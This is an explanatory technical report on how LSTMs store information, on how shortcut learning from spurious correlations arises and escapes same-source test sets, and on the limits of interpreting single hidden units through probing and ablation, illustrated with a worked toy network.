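# Examining LSTM hidden units and detecting spurious correlations in sequence models

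## How an LSTM works and what a spurious correlation is

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, the frames of a sound recording or a year of daily rainfall, one step at a time. At each step it updates a list of numbers that summarises the sequence so far, which it uses to make its prediction. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997. LSTMs were the usual choice for translation and text generation until after 2017, when they were displaced by transformers, which compare all positions of a sequence with one another directly. LSTMs are still used for tasks such as flood forecasting.

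An LSTM learns its prediction rule from labelled examples. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions match the labels, and many different rules can produce that match. Some of them use a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training examples but not elsewhere. A network with such a rule can pass every routine test. To tell whether an LSTM uses one, an examiner needs to know how the network stores information and what is wrong with the cue.

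### From recurrence to the LSTM

A recurrent network applies the same function F, with the same weights, at every step. F takes the current input x and the previous state h, and returns a new state. After three steps the state is F(x₃, F(x₂, F(x₁, h₀))), so the last state depends on every input.

In the simplest version, F multiplies the input and the old state by weight matrices, adds the results and applies tanh, a function whose values lie between −1 and 1. This version has trouble learning connections between distant steps. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.8, about 0.00001 of the signal remains after fifty steps, so the network hardly learns that an input fifty steps earlier mattered.

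The LSTM avoids this by carrying a second vector, the cell state c, which changes mainly by addition. With the letters that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give to the gates, one layer computes:

```
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + R_i h_(t-1) + b_i)       input gate
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + R_f h_(t-1) + b_f)       forget gate
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + R_o h_(t-1) + b_o)       output gate
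g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + R_g h_(t-1) + b_g)    candidate

c_t = f_t * c_(t-1) + i_t * g_t            cell state
h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)                      hidden state
```

The matrices W weigh the current input, the matrices R weigh the previous hidden state, and the vectors b are biases. Training sets the values of W, R and b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a weighted sum of 2.2 gives a gate value of 0.90 and a sum of −2.2 gives 0.10. The star means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. A hidden unit is one coordinate of the layer, with its memory cell, three gates and output.

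The forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate sets how much of the result passes to other parts of the network. The 1997 version had no forget gate; Felix Gers and colleagues added it a few years later so that a cell could reset itself. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard design with eight variants, each differing in one component, over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant did significantly better than the standard, and removing the forget gate or the tanh applied to the cell state before output hurt performance most.

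### One cell through three steps

In a simple example, a single cell starts empty, with c₀ = 0. It receives an input worth keeping at the first step and nothing relevant at the second. The output gate opens at the third.

| Step | f | i | g | o | c | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90×0 + 0.90×0.80 = 0.720 | 0.10×tanh(0.720) = 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.95×0.720 − 0.05×0.60 = 0.654 | 0.10×tanh(0.654) = 0.057 |
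| 3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95×0.654 + 0.10×0.50 = 0.671 | 0.90×tanh(0.671) = 0.527 |

Because the update is a sum, the final memory splits into contributions from each step. Step 1 added 0.720, which two forget gates of 0.95 reduced to 0.650. Steps 2 and 3 contribute −0.029 and 0.050, for a total of 0.671, so nearly all of the final memory came from the first input. The error signal travelling back along the cell shrinks by the same two factors of 0.95. As Karpathy and colleagues point out, addition passes the signal back unchanged and only the forget gate interrupts it. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 still passes 37% of the signal after a hundred steps.

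The table also shows why c and h need separate names. Between steps 2 and 3, the memory c barely changed, from 0.654 to 0.671, while the output h rose from 0.057 to 0.527. Only the output gate had changed much. Someone looking at h alone would conclude that the information was first stored at step 3, when the cell had held it since step 1.

In the standard equations, the gates and later layers receive the hidden state h, not the cell state c. One cell can therefore affect another only at the next step, through its gated output and the matrices R. Some versions add "peephole" connections that feed c directly to the gates. The hidden state always stays between −1 and 1, but repeated additions can push c well past 1. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, a paper on modernised LSTMs, note that c would be unbounded without the squashing function. At the end of the sequence, a final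 layer usually computes the prediction score as a weighted sum of the coordinates of h.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state and uses one gate to control how much old content it keeps and how much new content it adds. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) presents the GRU's equations alongside those of the LSTM. Newer recurrent layers such as Mamba-3 and Kimi Delta Attention keep a matrix of memory values. In the general form given in *StateFlow* (2026), they update this matrix linearly, with coefficients that depend on the current input but not on the previous state, so training can process a whole sequence in parallel.

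### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and distribution shift

Suppose a clinic records people with a voice disorder in one room and healthy volunteers in another. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, call this a rather common scenario in medical data. The room's background hum predicts the diagnosis, perhaps as well as anything in the voice does, but it would not predict the diagnosis at a clinic that records everyone in the same room.

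The hum is a case of spurious correlation, which is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably where the model is used. Statisticians instead call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use an example to show why this meaning fits prediction badly. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one will keep predicting the other well even though neither causes the other. When Bell and Wang coded 65 machine learning papers on the subject, very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not something a person would have used, or did harm. This report uses the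 definition about new data because it is the one an examiner can check.

*UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts a label y and an attribute a as spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y) in the training data. If half of all recordings come from patients but 95% of recordings with the hum do, the hum and the patient label meet this definition. But the disorder's real effect on the voice meets it too, as any informative feature must. The hum differs in that its relation to the label changes between training and use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this difference by requiring that, given the label, the core features have the same distribution in training and in use, while the spurious features do not.

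*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists several sources of such correlations: biased selection, groups that are much larger than others, and sampling noise, which in a small dataset can make an irrelevant cue look informative.

A spurious correlation is a property of the data, while a shortcut is a model's reliance on such a correlation. *UNMASK* makes this distinction and allows that a trained model may exploit only some of the spurious cues in its data. Finding the hum in the recordings therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. Researchers use the term "shortcut" loosely, however. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a decision rule that succeeds on data like the training data and fails on data that differ. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*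 (2026) observes that researchers still have no single formal definition, and discusses both that criterion and a causal one.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes two kinds. The first is a change of domain. In the Camelyon17 benchmark, for example, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth, which may stain its slides differently. The second is a change in the mix of groups. In a collection of celebrity photographs with very few blond men, models that predict hair colour typically learn to use the person's sex, and so misclassify blond men. A shift causes errors through a shortcut only if it affects the cue the model relies on, so a network can work for years and then fail when somebody replaces a microphone.

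### The example network

We can state these ideas exactly with a small invented network that reads a short sequence and labels it +1 or −1. Each sequence contains two useful pieces of information, which the network's hidden units carry to the last step.

The true evidence, s, always has the sign of the label. In 80% of cases it is clear and has size 1; in the other 20% it is faint and has size 0.3. The marker, m, is +1 or −1 and is the spurious cue. In the training data it agrees with the label in 95% of cases, equally often in clear and faint ones. In the clinic, s would be the quality of the voice and m the hum of the room. The score is

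score = s + 0.4m,

and its sign is the prediction. A prediction is right when the label times the score is positive. That leaves four kinds of case:

| Evidence | Marker | Share of training data | Label × score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | agrees | 76% | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | right |
| Clear | disagrees | 4% | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | right |
| Faint | agrees | 19% | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | right |
| Faint | disagrees | 1% | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | wrong |

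The network is wrong only when the evidence is faint and the marker doesn't match the label. If the marker matches the label in a fraction q of cases, accuracy is 1 − 0.2 × (1 − q). On data like the training data, q is 0.95 and accuracy is 99%. When the marker is random, q is 0.5 and accuracy is 90%. When the marker matches in only 5% of cases, as it might if the clinic swapped its rooms, accuracy is 81%. A rule that used s alone would be 100% accurate in all three conditions.

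### Why a test set from the same source misses the shortcut

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random part of the data before training and score the model on it afterwards. The example network scores 99%, give or take sampling error. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of accuracy at q = 0.95, but no information about accuracy at 0.5 or 0.05, because every case in it comes from a source where the marker usually agrees.

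A second network ignores the marker and makes a mistake on a random 1% of cases. Both networks score 99% on the held-out data, so that score cannot be used to distinguish them. After the clinic swaps its rooms, the first network's score falls to 81%, while the second's stays at 99%.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the same thing with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A network could solve the task by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules do well on new images made in the same way. The experimenters found that their network had learned location only when they moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance. Ferrer and colleagues accordingly list it as a common mistake to take test data from the same original set as the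 training data when spurious correlations exist. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the dataset, has the same weakness because every part comes from the same source.

The held-out data do contain some cases where the marker disagrees, and an examiner can score them separately. The example network gets 100% where the marker agrees and 80% where it disagrees, which reveals the shortcut. But the examiner must already suspect the marker, have a record of it for each case, and have enough exceptions to measure accuracy on them. If the marker had agreed in every training case, there would be no exceptions to score.

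### Why training rewards the marker

Training settles on s + 0.4m, even though s alone makes no errors, because it minimises a loss rather than the number of errors. The usual loss for two labels is ln(1 + e^(−label × score)), which keeps falling as a correct score moves further from zero. With s alone, a faint case has a score of only 0.3 in the right direction and a loss of 0.554. Adding the shortcut, 0.4m, lowers the loss to 0.403 in the nineteen faint cases out of twenty where the marker matches the label, and raises it to 0.744 in the twentieth. The average loss over faint cases falls from 0.554 to 0.420. The average loss over clear cases also falls, though by less, and the average over all the data falls from 0.361 to 0.269.

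The network lowers the loss both by putting more weight on s and by using m. With a score of 5s, the average loss is 0.046. With 5s + 2m, which gives the same predictions as s + 0.4m, it is 0.018. The clear cases already have almost no loss at 5s, so nine tenths of the improvement comes from the faint ones.

In this simple setting, training long enough would remove the marker's influence, but slowly. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies nearly the same arrangement, a linear classifier with one fully reliable feature and one two-valued spurious feature. The spurious feature's relative weight approaches zero, but only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and it shrinks more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger. Halving the marker's relative weight therefore requires squaring the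 training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

The example network shows where this comes from. Suppose s has weight w and m has weight b, and the loss is the exponential loss e^(−label × score), which Nagarajan and colleagues use. The average loss is then a factor that depends only on w, multiplied by 0.95e^(−b) + 0.05e^b. The second factor is smallest at b = ½ ln 19, about 1.47, for any w. Training therefore takes b to about 1.47 and holds it there while w grows slowly. When w reaches 3.7, the ratio b/w is 0.4, which gives the example network. The errors disappear only once w passes 4.9 and the ratio drops below 0.3. In practice, people stop training earlier than the theory assumes. Greff and colleagues, for instance, stopped after 150 passes through the data, or sooner if fifteen passes brought no improvement on a validation set. On a validation set from the same source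 as the training data, dropping the marker would improve accuracy by at most one percentage point.

With more inputs, longer training may not help at all. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input equalled the label. Another, ten times larger in scale, agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The model got every training example right, yet scored below 40% on test data in which the second input agreed only 10% of the time, and after 50,000 passes it was still no better than chance. It had used the larger input for the training examples where that input agreed with the label, and had memorised the noise in the others. The researchers attribute this, with a proof, to gradient training's bias towards solutions with small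 weights. Relying on the larger input and memorising noise for the exceptions requires less weight than relying on the input that equals the label.

In all these cases, the true evidence was as easy to compute as the cue. In real sequences it is often harder to compute. A diagnosis may depend on how several moments in a recording relate, while the hum is present in every frame. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a small two-layer network whose label depends on whether two inputs differ, with a third, spurious input that usually matches the label. They prove that the network learns the spurious feature first, exponentially fast, and that the growth of this feature then hinders learning of the real pattern. If exceptions to the spurious correlation are rare enough, accuracy on them goes to zero, even with enough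 data to learn the real pattern had the spurious feature been absent. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, early evidence in the paper suggests that the network eventually learns the real pattern but also keeps the spurious feature.

These proofs cover linear models and a two-layer network, but not LSTMs. The same incentive still applies to an LSTM classifier because it typically ends in a weighted sum of hidden units trained on the same kind of loss. Only examining a given LSTM can show how strongly the incentive has affected it.

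## Why a single hidden unit rarely explains a prediction

Trained networks rarely contain a hidden unit that responds to only one cue. An examiner who suspects a shortcut might start by looking for one, because if a unit of the clinic's LSTM responded only to the hum of the room, its weight in the final layer would show how much the hum affects the prediction. The simplest reason such units are rare is that two units can each respond to a mix of two cues, and the example network can do this without changing any of its predictions.

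### Two cells that share the evidence and the marker

Suppose the example network has two cells, which hold these values at the last step:

```
c1 = 0.1 (s + 0.5m)
c2 = 0.1 (s − 0.5m)
```

The output gates are fully open. The factor 0.1 keeps both values within ±0.15, where tanh changes a number by less than 1%, so the outputs h1 and h2 are almost equal to c1 and c2. The final layer weighs the units 0.9 and 0.1, and multiplies the result by ten to undo the scaling:

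```
score = 10 (0.9 h1 + 0.1 h2)
      ≈ 0.9 (s + 0.5m) + 0.1 (s − 0.5m)
      = s + 0.4m
```

This is the score from before. For a sequence whose label is +1, the cells hold:

| Evidence | Marker | 10 × c1 | 10 × c2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | agrees | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Clear | disagrees | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Faint | agrees | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Faint | disagrees | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

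Both cells mix the evidence with the marker. The marker can be recovered from their difference, since 10(c1 − c2) = m, and the evidence from their sum, since 5(c1 + c2) = s. A weighted combination of units like these is called a direction, and this network represents the marker along a direction rather than in any single unit.

Correlations between units and cues don't separate the evidence's effect on a unit from the marker's. Over the training data, c1 has a correlation of 0.98 with the evidence and 0.94 with the marker. For c2, the correlation even gives the wrong direction for the marker's effect. The marker enters c2 with a minus sign, but its correlation with c2 is +0.51, because a marker of +1 usually comes with positive evidence, which raises c2 by more than the marker lowers it.

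The network's behaviour doesn't show what each unit represents either. A network with c1 = 0.1s and c2 = 0.1m, read out with weights 1 and 0.4, computes the same score, and its second unit is exactly the marker unit the examiner hoped for. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the general argument. If a layer's values are multiplied by a rotation matrix O and the next layer's weights by the inverse of O, the two cancel. When there is no nonlinearity between the layers, the output is therefore the same for every rotation, even though the meaning of each unit can be almost anything.

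The idea that networks spread concepts over units is older than the LSTM. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 1986. Trained LSTMs differ in how widely they spread information. The usual test is ablation, replacing a unit's value with a neutral one to see what changes. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) reports ablating LSTMs with 128 units, one unit at a time. The units contributed about equally to accuracy in a network trained on protein data, but some mattered much more than others in networks trained on carbon dioxide levels and on handwritten digits.

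The gate design and starting weights also affect how widely an LSTM spreads information across its units. *Slower is Better* (2021) compares several 128-unit LSTMs on a task that requires holding information for 200 or 500 steps. In a variant built to forget more slowly, a small group of units kept the information for the whole delay, and removing that group hurt performance more than removing random units. In the 200-step task, an LSTM initialised for long memories lost accuracy faster than the others when units were removed at random. The researchers took this as a sign that it had spread the memory across many units.

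### Later gates change what a value is worth

Suppose the examiner does find a unit that holds the marker at step t. The contribution of that value to a prediction at step T depends on what the gates do in between. If the gates and candidates stay as they are, raising c_t by a small amount δ raises c_(t+1) by f_(t+1)δ and c_(t+2) by f_(t+2)f_(t+1)δ. By step T the factor is the product of all the forget gates along the way:

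```
direct effect of c_t on c_T = f_(t+1) × f_(t+2) × ... × f_T
```

As with the error signal, the change is multiplied by the forget gate at each later step. A hundred gates of 0.99 leave 0.37 of it, and a hundred gates of 0.9 leave 0.00003. If one gate is 0.01 and the other ninety-nine are 0.99, 0.004 is left. The effect on the score is this product times o_T(1 − tanh²c_T), which accounts for the output gate and the squashing, times the unit's weight in the final layer. The gates at each later step depend on the input at that step, so the same value in the same unit can decide the outcome for one recording and have almost no effect on another.

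In the example network, even a single step can change a prediction. If a late input lowers the first cell's forget gate to 0.4 while the second cell keeps everything, the score becomes 0.36(s + 0.5m) + 0.1(s − 0.5m) = 0.46s + 0.13m. The marker's weight relative to the evidence falls from 0.4 to 0.28, and the faint cases with a contrary marker are now predicted correctly, though barely. The direction that isolates the marker also changes, since the difference 10(c1 − c2), which used to equal m, is now −0.6s + 0.7m.

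*Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (Levy, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula for splitting a cell's memory into contributions from each step. The weight of each step's candidate is its input gate multiplied by every later forget gate. Each cell has its own weights, so two cells can draw on quite different parts of the same sequence.

The product covers only the direct path. A change in c_t also affects every cell through h and the matrices R. In *h-detach*, Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) write the derivative over one step as A + B, where A holds the path through the cell state and B holds the paths through h. Over a hundred steps, the derivative is a product of a hundred such sums, which expands to 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Only one of those terms uses the cell-state path throughout. The entries of B grow with the recurrent weights, so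 when those weights are large, the indirect terms can outweigh the direct one.

Kanuparthi and colleagues studied how this imbalance makes long connections hard to learn during training. When they randomly blocked the error signal from flowing back through h, LSTMs learned to reproduce a sequence after a delay of 300 steps with 100% accuracy, while ordinary training reached about 82% at best. An examiner can use the same algebra to see that a forget-gate product near zero doesn't prove the marker is gone, because the network may have copied it to another cell before the first one erased it.

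A language model can do fairly well on direct paths alone. Levy and colleagues trained LSTM language models in which neither the gates nor the candidates took h as input, so the cell state was the only link between steps. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, was 83.3 for the medium-sized model, against 83.9 for the ordinary LSTM, and 82.9 against 78.8 for the large one. Removing the gates instead raised perplexity to 140.9 and 126.1. However, an ordinary LSTM has the indirect paths available in training and may well use them.

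### The same unit at different steps

Information can also move from one unit to another through indirect paths. In a pair of units without gates, for example, the value of unit 1 might move to unit 2 at each step, while the value of unit 2 moves to unit 1 with its sign reversed. If an input of 1 arrives in unit 1, the two units then hold (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) over four steps. Unit 1 is positive when the input is new and negative two steps later, so a label based only on the first step would be wrong at the third.

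Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, found trained networks doing something close to this. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat each input after a fixed delay. In the linear ones, the hidden state is a sum over past inputs in which each input has a direction that depends on its age:

```
h_t = W x_t + R W x_(t−1) + R² W x_(t−2) + ...
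```

With two units, the directions formed a spiral that shrank towards zero, so old inputs faded as they rotated. Networks that used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, instead stored inputs on the negative side of the readout until they were due to be output. The readout gives zero for anything on that side, so a cue can stay in memory without affecting the current output.

Sharma and colleagues did not use LSTMs, and an LSTM's cell state is more stable than this. A forget gate can shrink what is in its cell but can't move it into another cell. Other recurrent networks also change the form of what they store. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes networks that store a series of items on a doughnut-shaped surface, whose curvature changes when the networks recall an item.

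*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) provides some direct evidence for LSTMs. The researchers removed ten units they had tentatively classed as integrators of long-range information. Compared with removing ten random units, this lowered the probability of the correct word less on average across all words, but more at the last position of a sentence. Removing nine units classed as controllers produced the reverse pattern. The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and the effect for the integrators is modest, but averaging over all positions would have hidden it.

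### More features than units

The example network has two cues and two units. A real network may need to represent many more features (properties of its input) than it has units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that each feature then can't have its own unit. The features can't all have perpendicular directions either, because a layer of n units has at most n mutually perpendicular directions.

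Superposition is the usual name for storing features in overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder can recover the value of every feature to a chosen accuracy.

A single unit can store two features. In a simple example, each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the unit holds h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear decoder interprets a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second, so it fails only when both occur together. With p = 0.05, that happens in about 1 in 400 inputs, and the decoder recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder can never recover more than half, however rare the features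 are. A weak result from a linear decoder is therefore poor evidence that a feature is missing.

Three features also fit into two units, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three, but when only one feature is active, a decoder with ReLU recovers it exactly. When all three are equally active, they cancel, and both units are zero, just as when no feature is active.

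*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks with a slight nonlinearity learn to represent more features than they have units when those features are rarely active. A linear network with fewer units than features can at best keep the directions in which the data vary most.

Memory adds to the crowding, because a network that must recall an input later needs a separate direction for it at each age, meaning the number of steps since it arrived. With d features and a delay of k steps, the network has to keep d(k + 1) combinations of feature and age apart. Sharma and colleagues gave two-unit networks five features of unequal importance. The networks kept all five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with a delay of three or more. A network either held a feature for the full delay or dropped it. These results come from the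 best of many training runs, and Shi and colleagues report that only 8% to 54% of the trained models showed the geometries in question.

The two cells of the example network both respond to both cues, but there is no superposition because the evidence lies along (1, 1) and the marker along (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to make the point that units with mixed responses don't prove superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) accordingly treats superposition as one subtype of distributed representation. Reading along the marker's direction in the example network returns only the marker, whereas under superposition it would also pick up other features. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and other causes each contribute to mixed units in a trained network. The definition of superposition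 assumes that every feature has a direction, which leaves out the magnitude-coded memories of some GRUs.

### Another seed, different units

Training starts from random weights, so which unit does what depends on the random seed. Part of this variation is only in how the units are numbered. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) notes that reordering the hidden units leaves a network's computation unchanged, as do certain changes of sign. In an LSTM, reversing the sign of one cell's candidate and of every weight applied to the cell's output negates the value the cell holds but leaves the predictions unchanged. Reordering and sign changes together give a layer of 50 units about 3 × 10⁷⁹ equivalent versions, so the label "unit 17" is meaningful only within one set of trained weights.

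If two networks differed only in how their units were numbered, an examiner could match the units one to one. The evidence for such a match is mixed, and most of it comes from networks other than LSTMs. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares image classifiers trained from different seeds. Their units matched better than randomly rotated axes did, and the match got worse as the rotation increased. But *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* reports that networks that seem similar when their neurons are reordered no longer do when single neurons are compared. Both findings can be true if units match better than chance but not exactly.

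Among hundreds of hidden units, some will correlate with almost anything by chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a score, first used on the language model GPT-2, that corrects for this. The score is a neuron's highest correlation with any neuron of a second network, minus its highest correlation with randomly rotated neurons of that network.

Recurrent networks that learn the same task can differ in their dynamics as well as in the arrangement of their units. *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2019) describes networks that all learned the logical rule AND. One settled into stable states, and another used different dynamics. But on a task that required a short oscillation, all the networks reached the same kind of solution.

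Retraining the example network could produce either the mixed pair of cells or the clean pair, and the network would rely on the marker equally in both cases. An examiner who has located the marker in one version has to look for it again after retraining, even if the accuracy and the shortcut are unchanged.

### What speaks for looking at units all the same

An LSTM's gates multiply each coordinate of the memory separately, so rotating the memory's axes would change what the network computes. This gives a reason to inspect individual units, since they aren't an arbitrary choice of axes. Between the near-linear cells of the example network and its final layer, though, a rotation leaves the predictions unchanged if the final layer's weights are adjusted to match.

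Suppose the network would do better if it dropped the marker halfway through the sequence and kept the evidence. The forget gates can't do this with the mixed pair, because each gate scales everything in its cell by the same factor, so clearing the marker also clears the evidence. If the marker has its own cell, closing that cell's forget gate erases the marker and leaves the evidence untouched. Training can therefore favor putting cues into separate units when the network must keep, drop or reveal them at different times. The tanh functions also act on one coordinate at a time, and *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) argues that such functions distinguish the unit axes from other directions, so that activity may cluster along them.

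This incentive doesn't force each unit to have a single meaning. In the example network, the gates treat both cues alike, so mixing them in one unit doesn't hurt performance. When a marker accompanies the evidence from start to finish, as a room's hum accompanies a voice, training does little to separate the two.

Some units are readable, including the text cells that Karpathy and colleagues found and parts of a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In one of the clearest cases, units track grammatical number, which an LSTM language model has to remember from a sentence's subject to its verb. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) identifies two units whose removal brought the model to around chance on the harder sentences, in which another noun has the opposite number. Removing one unit hurt performance only when the subject was plural,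 and removing the other only when it was singular. This fits the argument about gates, since the model needs the number until the verb and can then discard it.

A plausible label for a hidden unit is weaker evidence than it looks. Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, collected the inputs that most strongly activated a neuron in the transformer BERT and looked for a common pattern. They found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for real neurons.

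Researchers who have searched LSTMs found that most units did not match the variables they had in mind. *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions* (2021) examines an LSTM agent that plays Symbolic Alchemy, a game in which potions change the value of stones. The agent's LSTM units responded mostly to combinations of stone and reward. The researchers found no unit that represented a single visual feature, and none that represented a specific hidden state of a stone separately from its reward.

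The contrast between single units and the whole layer is sharper in Stepanik (2023), *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k*. A hundred people played a version of rock-paper-scissors against a computer program that used one of three levels of reasoning. At level 0 it chose its moves with fixed probabilities, at level 1 it played the best reply to a level-0 player, and at level 2 it played the best reply to a level-1 player. Stepanik trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units on the games. Excluding moves the program made at random, the LSTM predicted the program's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

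The LSTM had received no information about levels. Stepanik then trained a probe, a small separate network that reads a chosen property from the hidden state, to predict the program's level from all 50 values. Within a few rounds, it was right in over 99% of test cases. When Stepanik joined two games played at different levels, the probe's prediction switched to the new level soon after the join. But plots of the individual units showed "no obvious order" that matched the levels or anything else one would expect to matter.

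The probe's success is solid evidence that the 50 values together contain the level. The finding about single units is less certain, because Stepanik judged them only by eye. A unit that followed the level loosely, or only late in a game, could easily look like noise on a plot. A separate probe for each unit would have been a fairer test.

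## Recording, labelling and switching off individual units

Stepanik's plots could not settle whether a single unit followed the program's level of reasoning, because a plot gives no number to compare with chance. A stricter study of units takes six steps:

1. Run the trained network on held-out sequences and save c, h and the three gates of every unit at every step.
2. Choose a property, such as the room's hum, and rank the units by how closely their values follow it.
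3. For the units at the top, read the inputs that gave the highest values alongside inputs drawn at random.
4. Write down a label that states when the unit should be high and when it should be low.
5. Test the label on new data.
6. Replace the unit's value and measure how the predictions change.

The first five steps establish what a unit responds to. Only the last one, ablation, tests whether the predictions depend on it.

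### Recording and ranking

Gates should be recorded too, because they show how long a unit can hold information. Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate of their character-level language models was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several cells had forget gates above 0.9 almost all the time, which makes them nearly perfect integrators, and no cell had a forget gate that stayed shut. The product of the forget gates across time steps is a better measure of retention, since this count treats gates of 0.91 and 0.999 as equally open.

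Regression can rank units by how well they track a numerical property. Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, trained LSTMs to recall the middle word of a sequence and suspected that the networks did it by counting. In a network with 100 units and sequences of 300 words, they used the recorded values to predict the number of words read so far. The whole cell state predicted the count almost exactly, with an R² (the share of variance that the regression explains) of 0.998. The two best single units tracked it roughly, with R² values of 0.919 and 0.901. The values of both units rose steadily up to the target word and then dropped to nearly zero.

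When a cue usually accompanies the label, a plain correlation does not distinguish the two, as happened with c2 in the example network. The examiner can separate them by comparing cases with the same label and equally clear evidence. Among clear positive cases, 10 × c1 is 1.5 when the marker agrees with the label and 0.5 when it disagrees, while 10 × c2 is 0.5 and 1.5 respectively. This comparison gives the right sign for both cells, but it relies on cases where the marker disagrees with the label. These are only 5% of the data, so the examiner may have to collect more of them.

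A high-ranking unit isn't necessarily important. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues measured how strongly each unit of several image classifiers favoured one class, then removed the units one at a time. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network for small photographs. A reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), showed that overall accuracy hid part of the damage, because removing one unit tended to hurt a few classes badly. When looking for a shortcut, it likewise helps to score the cases where the cue agrees with the label separately from those where it disagrees.

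### From top activations to a tested label

Karpathy and colleagues trained models on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel's source code, then found their readable cells by colouring text according to tanh(c). One cell started each line at a high value and decayed with every character until the next line break, so it tracked the length of the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger as the code's indentation deepened.

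One quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back through only 100. The researchers hypothesize that such cells learn from shorter passages and then generalize to longer ones. The example shows that a unit can carry a cue for longer than the training window.

Coloured text is easy to over-interpret because the highest values show what a unit responds to most strongly, but not what else raises its activation or how often the same pattern leaves it unchanged. Looking at random inputs as well helps reveal both. The apparent meaning of a unit can also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reports that the top sentences for one neuron suggested a different meaning in each of three datasets. In the clinic, a unit that seems to track the hum might instead track the microphone, and recordings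 from a second building could show which it tracks.

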